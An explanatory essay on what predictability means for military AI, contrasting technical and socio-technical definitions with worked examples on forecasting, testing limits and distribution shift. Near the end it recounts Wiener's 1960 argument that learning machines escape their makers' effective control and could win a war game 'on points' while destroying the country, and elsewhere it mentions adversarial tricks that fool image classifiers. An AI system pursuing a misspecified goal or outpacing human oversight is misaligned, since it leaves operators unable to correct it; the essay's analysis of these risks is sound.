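# Defining the predictability of AI systems in security and defence: technical and socio-technical definitions

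## What it means to predict an AI system

The predictability of an AI system is the degree to which someone can foresee what the system will do. Armed forces want it in the software they buy, and governments and humanitarian organisations ask for it in the rules they propose for military AI, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Some want to know whether software will perform in the field as it did in testing, while others want to know whether anyone can foresee what will happen when particular people use it in a particular place.

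*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, frames predictability as the question "what will an AI system do?" Nobody can answer that question as it stands.

Suppose a company builds an image-recognition component that flags military vehicles in aerial pictures. In tests, it flags 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones (both figures are invented). The component does not aim or fire anything. What happens after a flag depends on the person or system that receives it.

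The company made the component by machine learning. Its engineers collected many correctly labelled pictures, and an automatic procedure adjusted the program until its labels mostly matched the engineers' labels. Nobody wrote rules for what a tank looks like. A participant at a March 2016 expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained that such a program recognises an image only on the basis of earlier images and has no human understanding of the object, according to the meeting's report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). So if the test pictures showed dry roads in summer and the aircraft flies over snow, the 95% may not hold. Engineers use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*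 (2025) lists among the dangers of AI weapons that they may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions.

### Five things to fix

Whether the vehicle component is predictable depends partly on who is predicting. The engineer has the test result for each picture. The soldier who sees the component's flags may have only a page of instructions and a week's experience, and may feel more confident than that experience warrants. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) studied the gap between how predictable people feel a system is and how well they predict it, using 200 people recruited online and a program that classifies the sentiment of a text. Explanations of the program's outputs changed how predictable people felt it was but did not improve how often they predicted it correctly. More randomness in the program made their predictions worse without making them feel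 less able to predict it. Still, people who reported feeling more able to predict the program tended to predict it better. Online volunteers using a text classifier are very different from trained soldiers, so the size of the gap in a military unit is unknown, but there is little reason to assume that it is zero.

Predictability also depends on what someone is trying to predict. It could be the error rate over the next thousand vehicles, whether the component will flag a particular lorry, or what will happen to the people inside that lorry. Someone can be well placed to predict the error rate but have little hope of predicting what happens to the people. A speaker at the 2016 meeting made a similar distinction for autonomous weapons, whose overall operation he expected to be predictable even where their individual actions might not be. The ICRC (2019) later attributed the unpredictable consequences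 of such weapons to what the user does not know at the moment of use, namely the specific target and the time and place of the attack.

How well someone can predict an AI system depends as much on the information they have as on who they are. A soldier who sees the picture next to the system's flag can check the flag against it, while a planner choosing equipment six months earlier has only the test report. Formal research on prediction builds in such limits from the start. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how well language models will score, limits the forecasting program's computing power and information. The program may, for example, have no access to the language model's answers.

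Predictions about an AI system differ in how far ahead they reach. Predicting how a system will handle the next image is a different task from predicting how it will behave over ten years of service, during which its software will be updated and an enemy may learn to disguise its trucks with paint.

The remaining question is how accurate a prediction needs to be, since predictability is, in practice, always a matter of degree. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) asked what level of predictability is appropriate for an AI weapon "in any given instance of use". That wording rules out a single threshold for every weapon and every occasion.

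Most of this fits into one formula. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), researchers from Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere measure how *un*predictable a system is. For the simplest case, a forecast made just before a single use, their measure is

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\; v\big) \right]$$

Here *i* is the task, such as a single picture, *s* is the system and *u* is its user. *V* is whatever makes the outcome good or bad, such as a correct label or the absence of harm. The forecaster p̂ gives probabilities for *V*, and *S* is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets further from the real outcome *v*. 𝓕_b is the set of all forecasters that can be built within a budget *b* of data, time and computing power. ℚ is the average penalty of the best of these forecasters over many cases. A low ℚ means the system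 is predictable.

Under the formula, ℚ changes with the budget even if the system stays the same, which everyday talk about predictability tends to hide. The formula also separates predictability from average performance. In the paper's hypothetical example, six self-driving systems all score 62.5% on average, so a buyer comparing averages would miss how much they differ in predictability. Anyone who knows how winding the road is can predict the first system's failures quite well, and anyone who knows how foggy it is can do the same for the second. Predicting the failures of two others requires both facts, and for the last two, even both facts together help little.

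Some uncertainty also remains however many resources a forecaster has. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is a 70% chance of heads. The researchers penalise a forecast by the squared difference between it and the result, so even this forecast receives an average penalty of 0.21, which more data won't lower.

A system that fails every time is perfectly predictable, with ℚ equal to zero, so predictability cannot be the only thing anyone wants from a weapon or a sensor. But predictability can make an imperfect system usable, because people who know in advance where it fails can avoid using it there.

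### How the word came into the weapons debate

The debate concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC deliberately defines them broadly enough to include weapons already in service, such as some missile defences for ships and bases and the Israeli Harpy, a munition that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks those that match its stored signatures. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The third expert meeting ran from 11 to 15 April 2016, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

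In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), his statement to talks on such weapons, the American technology ethicist Wendell Wallach explained why predictability needed a definition. He argued that the engineering term "reliability" had been enough for older weapons, because testing and field records showed with some certainty how often they would fail. A second term became necessary only because that standard no longer sufficed for increasingly autonomous machines and programs that learn.

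Wallach argued, roughly, that an autonomous system is a complex adaptive system, which adjusts to its surroundings and whose parts interact in ways that occasionally surprise its makers. Only exhaustive testing could show whether a given system will do so, and such testing is prohibitively expensive where it is possible at all. Each repaired fault or added feature can also alter behaviour elsewhere in the system, so the testing has to start over. The problem is worse for a system that learns in use, because it has changed since its last test, and Wallach considered continual retesting impossible. He concluded that states should prohibit autonomous weapons broadly, with perhaps a few exceptions.

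How much of this applies to the vehicle component? Less than one might think. The argument is at its strongest against systems that go on learning in the field, and machine learning doesn't require that. Learning can take place in advance or during operation, as a participant at the ICRC's meeting had pointed out a month before. Engineers can freeze the vehicle component after training and test it again after each update, at a price. Their harder problem is distribution shift, where the component stays the same and the world in front of the camera does not. Wallach's was also a short statement, with no test data behind its claims about cost. Still, he was surely right that a failure rate no longer settled the matter. (His own definition of predictability, which ties it to behaviour within the task limits of the design, is rather tamer than the worries that led him to it.)

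The ICRC produced the other early statement, in two documents of the same year. Its March meeting brought together representatives of 20 states and 14 individual experts. In the meeting report, published in August, the ICRC explained predictability as "knowledge of how the machine will function in a given context" and reliability as "knowledge of how often the machine will function as intended". Both explanations appear in brackets in summaries of what speakers said, so they carry less weight than a text negotiated by governments, but they clearly distinguish the two terms. One speaker mentioned the American Patriot missile-defence system, which in one period had apparently fired on its own side in two out of 13 engagements. A commander can learn something about the system's reliability from such a figure, but cannot use it to predict which engagement will go wrong.

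The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), the earlier of the two documents, was written for the UN talks in April. It refers to the weapon's foreseeable effects, or "the predictability of the outcomes of using the weapon". In it, reliability means robustness against failure, malfunction and hacking. Most of the disagreement is about whether predictability concerns a weapon's functioning or the outcomes of using it. A speaker in March had described a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack and complete freedom over how it gets there. An engineer who knew exactly which object the robot would attack might never have considered that it could drive through a village to reach it.

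The ICRC's April paper also named developments likely to make weapons less predictable. One is greater mobility, which exposes a weapon to more varied surroundings. This is distribution shift again, but affecting the whole weapon. Others are systems that change their own functioning in response to their surroundings, and swarms, in which many weapons react to one another.

Predictability matters to a humanitarian organisation because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places its duties on the people who plan and decide upon an attack. The duty of distinction obliges them to tell civilians and civilian objects from military targets. The duty of precautions obliges them, among other things, to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A speaker told the March meeting that commanders cannot do either if they do not know when, how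 and where a machine will attack. Corvinak's *Lethal autonomy machine learning operation and predictability* (2025) makes the same point about the designer or operator, and treats their ability to predict the weapon's behaviour as essential to meeting legal obligations.

The matter remains open after ten years. In a recent submission to the UN, UNIDIR traced unpredictable and potentially harmful outcomes of military AI to the quality, availability and biases of data. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (October 2025) still called for an international instrument to prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

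### From narrow to broad

Definitions of predictability range from narrow and technical to broad and socio-technical. The narrowest treat predictability as a property of the system or component, which engineers judge against the specification and the tests. For the vehicle component, this means checking whether the 95% and 1% figures hold in use. The broadest definitions cover whatever results from the system together with its place of use, its users, their organisation and the people it affects. The outcome for the vehicle component then also depends on who receives a flag, how long they have to look at it, what they are allowed to do next, and who else is on the road.

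Other definitions fall between these extremes, and many arguments about whether a system "is predictable" are between people using different definitions. The formula above does not settle which one to use. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* presents the formula as covering anything from one person using one system to a complex social and technical environment, depending on what is entered for the task, system, user and outcome. Broader definitions are harder to apply, though. A test set might contain thousands of labelled vehicles, but no one has thousands of comparable battles on which to train a forecaster, and people may disagree on how to score the result.

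Writers do not use "narrow" and "broad" in the same way. The ICRC's 2019 paper *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* reserves "narrow sense" for knowing how a system carries out its task. This differs from knowing whether the system performs to specification, since an engineer can confirm that a component meets its specification without knowing how it tells a tank from a tractor. The terms "technical" and "socio-technical", used by Taddeo and colleagues, come closer to describing the two ends of the range of definitions.

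The company's data sheet for the vehicle component gives two percentages and describes the pictures used to measure them. It doesn't specify the country, season or traffic where the component will be used, the soldier who will watch the screen, or the soldier's orders for responding to a flag. Under a narrow definition of predictability, these details are someone else's responsibility, but under a broad one they must be specified before anyone can call the component predictable.

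## Predictability as consistent technical performance

For the company that sells the vehicle component, the component is predictable if it flags about the same shares of military and civilian vehicles for the army as it did in the tests. Holland Michel calls this technical predictability, the degree to which a system performs in use as it did in testing or in earlier use. Wallach similarly defined a weapon as predictable if, "within the task limits for which the system is designed", it behaves as people anticipated and the intended result follows. He said that only a law of physics is absolutely predictable and that everything else is predictable to some degree, which one could in theory write as a probability.

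This narrow definition has practical advantages. An engineer can measure predictability by running the component on labelled pictures and counting the errors. A defence ministry can write the result into a contract, along with the conditions under which it must hold. If the component then falls short under those conditions, the fault lies with the developer, not with the soldier who watched the screen. A software company could not make such a promise about what will happen on the road after a flag, because it has no means of keeping it. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, the announcement of Holland Michel's study, said it was unclear how anyone could measure and enforce appropriate thresholds of predictability. The narrow definition at least makes measurement possible for a component with a test set.

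Some people who want more AI in war call for this kind of measurement. In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a June 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carol Kuntz urges the US Defense Department to develop tools that measure and reduce the errors of military AI. She traces those errors to the training data, the algorithm and the way users interpret its results. The narrow definition covers only errors from the first two sources.

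Under Wallach's wording, a company can make a component more predictable either by improving it or by narrowing its "task limits". If the component performs badly over snow, for example, the company can improve its performance there or write "not for use over snow" on the data sheet. A supplier could keep excluding conditions until only sunny days on a test range were left. A buyer therefore needs to know how much of the job falls within the limits, as well as how the component performs there.

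### Failing rarely and failing predictably

A system can be more reliable than another, meaning that it works as intended more often, and still be less predictable. For example, hypothetical recognition system A fails at random in 10% of cases, while system B fails in 20% of cases, whenever there is fog and only then. System B is less reliable but more predictable, because operators who know when there will be fog also know when it will fail, while they cannot know when system A will fail.

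The Brier score measures the difference. It is the squared penalty from the earlier coin example, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

For A, the best possible forecast is 90% every time. Nine times in ten the gap between forecast and outcome is 0.1, and one time in ten it is 0.9, so the expected score is

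$$0.9 \times (0.9 - 1)^2 + 0.1 \times (0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09$$

A forecaster with a weather report predicts 0% for B in fog and 100% otherwise, and scores 0. Without the report, the best forecast for B is 80% every time, which gives an expected score of 0.16, worse than the score for A. Which system is more predictable therefore depends on whether the forecaster knows the weather.

A commander choosing between the two would often do better with B, keeping it on the ground in fog and getting no failures at all on the other 80% of occasions. A offers no such option. (This assumes that the operation can wait for clear weather. It also assumes that the enemy has not worked out the pattern, because an enemy who has will move in fog.)

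The example also shows that the narrow definition is ambiguous. Suppose engineers tested both systems in a region where there is fog in 20% of cases, and the army then uses them on a coast where there is fog in half. A still fails in 10% of cases, but B now fails in 50%. If predictability means performing as in testing, A is predictable and B is not, because B's success rate is 30 percentage points below its test figure. If it means that someone can foresee individual failures, B is as predictable as before. A forecaster who knows only B's test average, and so keeps giving it an 80% chance of success, now scores 0.34, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

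Stating performance separately for each condition that matters solves this problem. B's failure rate is 100% in fog and 0% in clear weather, both in the tests and on the coast. The narrow definition is therefore strongest when it refers to results under each condition. A contract that specified only an overall percentage would favour A for its consistency and leave out the conditions in which B works reliably.

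### Predicting success case by case

Fog is an easy example because one fact is enough to predict the outcome. Real systems tend to fail for several reasons at once, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes training a second model to find them. This model takes what is known about the case and gives the probability that the first model, which does the job, will succeed. The paper calls the *V* in its formula a "validity indicator", and it can be correctness, safety or something like response time.

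The second model can predict the first one's mistakes without reproducing its answers. For the vehicle component, it might learn that lorries half hidden by trees often lead to mistakes, without deciding whether a particular lorry is military. A system's behaviour can also be entirely predictable when its success is not. If a component flags every vehicle as military, anyone can predict what it will do, but to predict which flags will be wrong, a forecaster has to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, which is the job the army bought the component to do. The paper makes this point about any classifier that always gives the same label, and it is a good reason to be wary of assuming that a simple system's mistakes are easy to predict.

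In one experiment that the paper describes, Burnell and colleagues (2022) tested such forecasts on results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents carry out navigation tasks to reach a reward. Forecasts based only on the overall success rate of all agents had a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better), barely better than always predicting 50%. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176. A model that also used the size, distance and vertical position of the reward reached 0.154. Adding every other recorded feature of the task lowered it only to 0.148, so each agent's success rate and the three reward features accounted for nearly all the improvement.

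The competition also produced an example of the trade-off between performance and predictability. An agent named Sparklemotion succeeded more often than one named Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to predict. A buyer who can withdraw the agent when the forecast is unfavourable may prefer Juohmaru, while one who has to use it every time should choose Sparklemotion.

Withdrawing a system when it will probably fail also loses some correct answers. Lexin Zhou and others (2022) measured this loss in an experiment that the paper also describes. They had four versions of the language model GPT-3 reformat untidy data, and trained a small model to predict when GPT-3 would succeed. Refusing every case with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers among the remaining cases rose from 55.2% to 69.2%.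 A higher threshold would raise that share further but discard more correct answers.

Many machine-learning programs also attach a confidence figure to each answer, which is in effect a forecast of whether the answer is correct. In the GPT-3 experiment, these figures predicted success slightly better than the external model did, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.125 for the largest version. But GPT-3 had to produce an answer before its confidence was available, while the external model could make its forecast beforehand. Confidence figures are based only on data the program itself has been given, which is a weakness when inputs are unfamiliar. The paper also cites OpenAI's finding that further training on human preferences made a language model's confidence a significantly worse guide to its accuracy.

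People are less promising forecasters than one might hope. The paper summarises work from 2024 which found that human ratings of a question's difficulty predict quite well whether a language model will answer it correctly, but that people made poor use of difficulty when they had to spot the models' errors themselves.

The paper uses forecasts like these to derive a "validity envelope", the largest set of cases in which the average success is at least ω and the forecaster's average penalty is at most σ. For System B, with ω at 100% and σ at zero, the envelope is all clear-weather cases, which make up 80% of the total. System A has no envelope with ω at 95%, because every case has the same 90% chance of success. Reporting the envelope partly closes the loophole in Wallach's task limits. The supplier can still exclude any cases it likes, but the buyer can see from the envelope's size how much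 of the job the system still covers.

An army deploying somewhere new needs forecasts for cases unlike those in the tests, where forecasting models are usually weak. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) aims to fix this for language models. It starts from the well-known limits of average scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't show whether the model will solve a given AIME problem, even if the problem is known to be very easy or very hard. The average is also a poor predictor of the model's scores on other mathematics tests.

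The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, most on a scale from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains, which affect its difficulty for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. For example, a question that resembles many on the internet may be easy for a model simply because the model has memorised something similar. A language model applied all 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked how well its ratings agreed with people's.

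They then worked out the abilities of 15 language models from how each model's success fell as the demands rose. In their illustration, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because the question demands a level of 4 on the second ability, where the system has only 2. For the actual forecasts, they trained a separate predictor, which used the demand ratings and a rating of how easily someone could guess the answer to estimate the chance of success on each question.

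These forecasts were better than those of two other kinds of predictor, one that used numerical summaries of the question's text and one that was a language model fine-tuned for the purpose. The advantage was greatest on tasks and whole benchmarks that were not used to train the predictors. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to the publication list of Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

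This is encouraging for the narrow definition because it suggests that predictions can hold up on new material if they are based on what makes a case hard. But a method can outperform rival predictors and still not be good enough for a weapon. The new material also consisted of questions with known answers, and nobody was trying to fool the models. To apply the method to the vehicle component, someone would first have to write scales for features such as camouflage, shadow and viewing angle, and then rate thousands of aerial pictures. That seems feasible but laborious, and the scales might still omit something that matters in the next war.

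### What testing can show

Every figure on the data sheet comes from a limited number of tests, and simple arithmetic shows how much they can establish. Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

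$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3. At the 95% confidence level, 300 trials without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

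Running thousands of tests is affordable with pictures but mostly not with missiles. Kuntz gives estimates of $40,000 to $60,000 for one interceptor of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range missiles, so 3,000 test shots would cost $120 million to $180 million in interceptors alone. Engineers can replace most of the shots with simulations, but the result then also depends on how closely the simulations match reality.

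The same arithmetic applies to the vehicle component's 1% rate of false flags. If the company tested 1,000 civilian vehicles and the component wrongly flagged ten, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%. With one wrong flag in 100 vehicles, it could be as high as 4.7%. A buyer can't tell which limit applies unless the data sheet also gives the number of vehicles tested.

Successive frames of the same lorry are not independent trials. An aircraft that films 30 lorries for a few minutes can easily bring back 3,000 frames, but if the component recognises a lorry in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next. The film is therefore closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000, and 30 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above roughly 10%. Breaking the results down by condition, which System B showed to be necessary, also multiplies the testing required. If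 the company divides 3,000 failure-free trials equally among ten combinations of season and terrain, each combination gets 300, and the failure rate in any one of them could still be 1%.

More trials can in principle solve all of these problems, but only if the test cases and the field cases come from the same pool, because the calculation depends on that assumption.

That assumption usually fails because of distribution shift, which Kuntz calls drift. Kuntz imagines an algorithm trained to find Russian army camps using pictures of exercises in a forested region. The Russians held the exercises in winter, when the trees were bare, and did not try to hide. They invade in spring, when leaves and good camouflage cover their camps. The engineers could have tested the algorithm on any number of exercise pictures and still measured only its error rate on exercises.

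Kuntz sees ways to reduce the problem. A vehicle that looks like a Russian tank, has the metal content of one and gives off the same heat probably is one, so an algorithm that combines several kinds of sensor should perform more reliably than one that relies on appearance. Businesses have also dealt with drift for years. Many measure how far incoming data has moved from the training data, and some replace the oldest training data at a fixed rate. Kuntz would also like some combat units to be able to collect new data and retrain an algorithm on the spot.

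Retraining, however, produces a different program, and the old test results apply only to the old one, which was Wallach's complaint about updates. A component that has to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean trials per version, or 36,000 a year if it is updated every month. The engineers could run the same 3,000 pictures through each new version within hours. But if they keep adjusting the component until it passes on those pictures, a clean run is no longer good evidence of how it will perform on others. They then need fresh labelled pictures of combat, which are hard to get. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies the scarcity of data about combat and war as a limit on what AI can predict there. A unit that retrains its algorithm overnight because the battlefield has changed is likely to have the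 fewest test pictures. In a fast-moving war, the army may therefore have to choose between a component that tested well for last month's conditions and one that suits today's conditions but has barely been tested.

The failure rate is an average over cases that turn up by chance, but an enemy can choose cases deliberately. Suppose the component misses only one pattern of paint in a million. If the enemy finds that pattern and puts it on every truck, the component will miss every truck. Kuntz mentions a study in which changes invisible to the naked eye led an image-recognition algorithm to label a photograph of a university building as a dinosaur. In another of her examples, an enemy programs its missiles to feint to the right for years, while the other side's defences learn the pattern, and then switches them to the left just before an invasion. The defenders' tests could have been flawless,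 but they relied on data that the enemy wanted them to collect.

Testers should act as the enemy themselves, but that only shows how a system performs against the tricks they thought of. There is no equivalent of the 3/*n* rule for tricks nobody has thought of.

### Whether the buyer can check

The contractual argument for the narrow definition depends on the buyer being able to check the supplier's figures, and Kuntz doubts that the US Defense Department can. She distinguishes between accuracy and robustness. Accuracy concerns a particular function on a particular day, while robustness concerns whether an algorithm that has worked in the past will be accurate in a future use that nobody can yet fully specify. Soldiers in the field need to know about accuracy, for example whether a missile will destroy one particular tank and nothing else, whereas commanders who authorise an operation in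 advance need to know about robustness, which is close to technical predictability from a planner's perspective.

In her account, some programmes have excellent measures of their own, but there is no indication of measures that work across the department, and it does not appear to be developing tools to predict accuracy. The department's official guidance asks for general qualities, such as AI that is "reliable" and "governable", which she considers worthy but far from enough. She relies mostly on the absence of any public sign of such work, so she can't rule out classified programmes. She wants the United States to build large networks that find targets and assign weapons to them, and she opposes new treaty bans on autonomous weapons. Her criticism carries more weight because she still says that no one should use AI-enabled capabilities, such as target-finding algorithms, until tools to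 predict accuracy exist.

Others take a similar view. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* describes proper benchmarking studies as rare in national security and proposes a shared set of defence benchmarks. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, claims that the department lacks the capacity to verify independently what any of its AI vendors deliver, although a departmental memorandum has ordered the creation of standardised testing methods. If that is right, a performance clause in a contract gives less assurance than it appears to, because if the 95% figure were wrong, the army would find out only by using the component.

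Kuntz does not ask for the same standard everywhere. An algorithm that searches hours of video for possible roadside bombs can afford more mistakes, because analysts will review what it finds without severe time pressure. For targeting, she wants commanders to be able to raise the level of confidence that an algorithm must reach before it identifies something as a target, for instance when a school class is visiting a military base. She would keep generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, out of targeting for the time being, since nobody can say precisely how often it will give a wrong answer. (She was writing in mid-2025 and expected this to change at some point.)

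Her report also describes a problem that component tests can miss even when everyone carries them out honestly. Military systems often chain several algorithms together. Small errors in different algorithms usually cancel out, but not if they are all biased in the same direction. In her example, experienced soldiers who served in the villages with the most guerrillas label pictures of everyday village objects as suspect or harmless. An algorithm trained on their labels then labels too many objects as suspect. A second algorithm uses these results to plan a search route through a village with hardly any guerrillas, where tense soldiers treat harmless things as threats. Tests on pictures from the original villages would not have revealed anything wrong with the first algorithm.

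Part of Kuntz's answer is to train soldiers to understand the assumptions behind an algorithm well enough to notice when an operation breaks one of them. She wants the fighting unit, as well as the department's testers, to make that check. In one of her cases, both the enemy and a friendly army drive Russian tanks. An algorithm that recognises Russian tanks could perform exactly as it did in testing, and it would pick out the friendly army's tanks along with the enemy's.

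## Knowing how a system works and knowing what it will do

An engineer could know exactly how Kuntz's algorithm recognises a Russian tank and still not know whose tanks it will pick out tomorrow. The ICRC's 2019 paper distinguishes these two kinds of predictability. Predictability in a "narrow sense" is knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and in a "broad sense" it is knowing the outcome of activating the system in a particular circumstance. "Process predictability" and "outcome predictability" are less confusing names, because the ICRC's narrow and broad senses do not match the narrow (technical) and broad (socio-technical) definitions.

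Both kinds of knowledge can concern the component alone or everything around it. For the vehicle component alone, knowing the process means knowing which features of a picture lead to a flag, and knowing the outcome means knowing which lorries it will flag. The army unit that uses the component also follows a process. A flag appears on a screen, a soldier has perhaps half a minute to look at it, and an officer decides what to do. An inspector could know that procedure thoroughly and still not know what will happen to the people in a particular lorry. A ministry that asks for predictability "in the narrow sense" may therefore get a test report when it wanted an account of how the software works, or the reverse.

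People can know what a system will do without knowing how it works, as with a well-tested image classifier. The ICRC's description of process predictability as a "sub-component" of outcome predictability suggests otherwise, because it implies that knowing the outcome requires knowing the process. The ICRC's examples show that people can also know how a system works without knowing what it will do.

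### A known process with an unknown outcome

The ICRC's clearest example is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine may be reliable, going off every time something above a certain weight presses on it, and everyone involved may know how it works, but nobody knows who will step on it or when. The ICRC blames this kind of unpredictability for the mines' indiscriminate effects, which led to the 1997 treaty prohibiting anti-personnel mines.

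Knowing how a mine works does little to help predict whether its victim will be a civilian. Suppose that 30% of the people who use a mined path are civilians, and that the next person along it will set off the mine. Without any other information, the best forecast is a 30% chance that the victim will be a civilian. Its expected squared penalty is 0.21, the same as for the coin in the earlier example that lands heads 70% of the time. Taking the mine apart to study its mechanism leaves the penalty at 0.21, whereas a forecaster who can see who is coming through binoculars gets close to zero, even without ever having seen a mine.

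Anti-radar weapons like the Harpy present the same difficulty. The user may know that the weapon attacks only one type of radar signature and never fails to do so, but not which radar it will find, where or when, or whether there will be civilians nearby. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons in general are unpredictable in outcome, because something in their surroundings triggers them. The degree of unpredictability varies, however, and a user who knows of only one radar within the weapon's range, on an uninhabited headland, can foresee a good deal. Limits on the time and area of operation also make the outcome easier to foresee, because they reduce the number of targets the weapon could find.

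Even when software follows fixed rules, knowing the rules is not enough to predict what it will do. Many air-defence systems fire when an object's speed and course fall within set ranges, so an engineer can work out the response to any given speed and course. But a friendly aircraft can meet the same conditions as a missile, and the ICRC mentions that such systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

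The landmine example is ambiguous about what it means to know a system's "process". People know the mine's trigger condition, a weight above some threshold, and a soldier can know that without knowing what a firing pin is. When the ICRC discusses machine learning, however, "process" means how and why the software arrived at its output. Anyone who knows a mine's mechanism can work out its trigger condition, but an engineer can have every number in a neural network, the kind of program behind most image recognition, and still be unable to say what will trigger it.

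### A known outcome with an unknown process

The ICRC points out that neither the developers nor the users of a machine-learning system know what it has learned. Some learning methods store their results in a form that people can inspect, although there can be too much for them to understand. Neural networks do not store their results this way, and the ICRC calls them "black boxes". Its summary for the UN talks describes their functioning as "neither predictable nor explainable".

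In 2019 "nor explainable" was a fair description, but "nor predictable" is true of the process and not always of the outcome. Once engineers have frozen the vehicle component, it normally gives the same picture the same label every time. Nobody can work out that label by reading the program's millions of numbers, but anyone can find it by running the program. Engineers can also measure how often the labels are wrong. If the component wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles on dry summer roads in repeated large tests, they know its error rate in that setting about as well as they know the failure rate of a fuse, without knowing why it flags anything.

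Different processes can produce the same measurements. Suppose every military vehicle in the test pictures has a gun barrel and stands in mud, while no civilian vehicle has a barrel or stands in mud. A version of the component that detects barrels and one that detects mud would both score perfectly, and more pictures of the same kind would not distinguish them. On dry ground, the mud detector would fail. An engineer who knew what it had learned would predict this, but one who had only the scores would discover it only if they thought, or happened, to test it on dry ground.

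Knowing how a system works is most useful for predicting what it will do in conditions that nobody has tested. An enemy will look for those conditions. The ICRC cites research in which small stickers on a stop sign made the image recognition of self-driving cars misread it as a speed-limit sign. A very good score on ordinary street signs would not have revealed this weakness.

Explainability is the degree to which someone can say why a system produced a particular output, usually after the event. A picture highlighting the pixels that counted most towards a flag is one such explanation. It may help an engineer discover that the system was responding to mud, but a soldier cannot use it to predict whether the next lorry will be flagged. Understandability depends on the person as well as the system, because an explanation that satisfies the designer may be useless to a conscript with a week's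 training.

Systems without neural networks can also be opaque. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) distinguishes systems whose learning method hides their reasoning from systems that have too many interconnected parts for a person to follow. A very large program with fixed rules could be explainable line by line even if nobody understood the whole. It might still be easy to predict in everyday use, as most people's experience with their phones suggests.

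### Wiener and Samuel

In 1960, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, centred an argument with Arthur Samuel on the connection between process and outcome. Samuel had written a program for IBM that learned to play checkers (draughts).

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was programs like Samuel's. The simplest game programs give fixed weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and choose the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically works out which weights would have fitted its won games better than its lost ones, then plays on with them. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them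 and had escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that later might be too late. A machine works faster than a person, so its makers may understand what it was doing only after it has finished. He added that automation leaves designers and operators without an effective grasp of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions, which makes it harder to foresee unwanted consequences in time to intervene. In the ICRC's terms, people first lose their understanding of the process and then, because of the machine's speed, their ability to predict the outcome. Wiener compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he receives no signals about his body's position. Similarly, an off switch is of little use if the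 operator cannot tell when the machine needs to be stopped.

He also applied the argument to war. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real experience, he wrote, because enough experience would probably have wiped out humanity. Programmers would have to use war games instead. If the rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

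*Science* printed Wiener's article in May and Samuel's reply in September. Samuel insisted, in passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules. In his view, to believe otherwise was to believe in magic or to think the human will an illusion.

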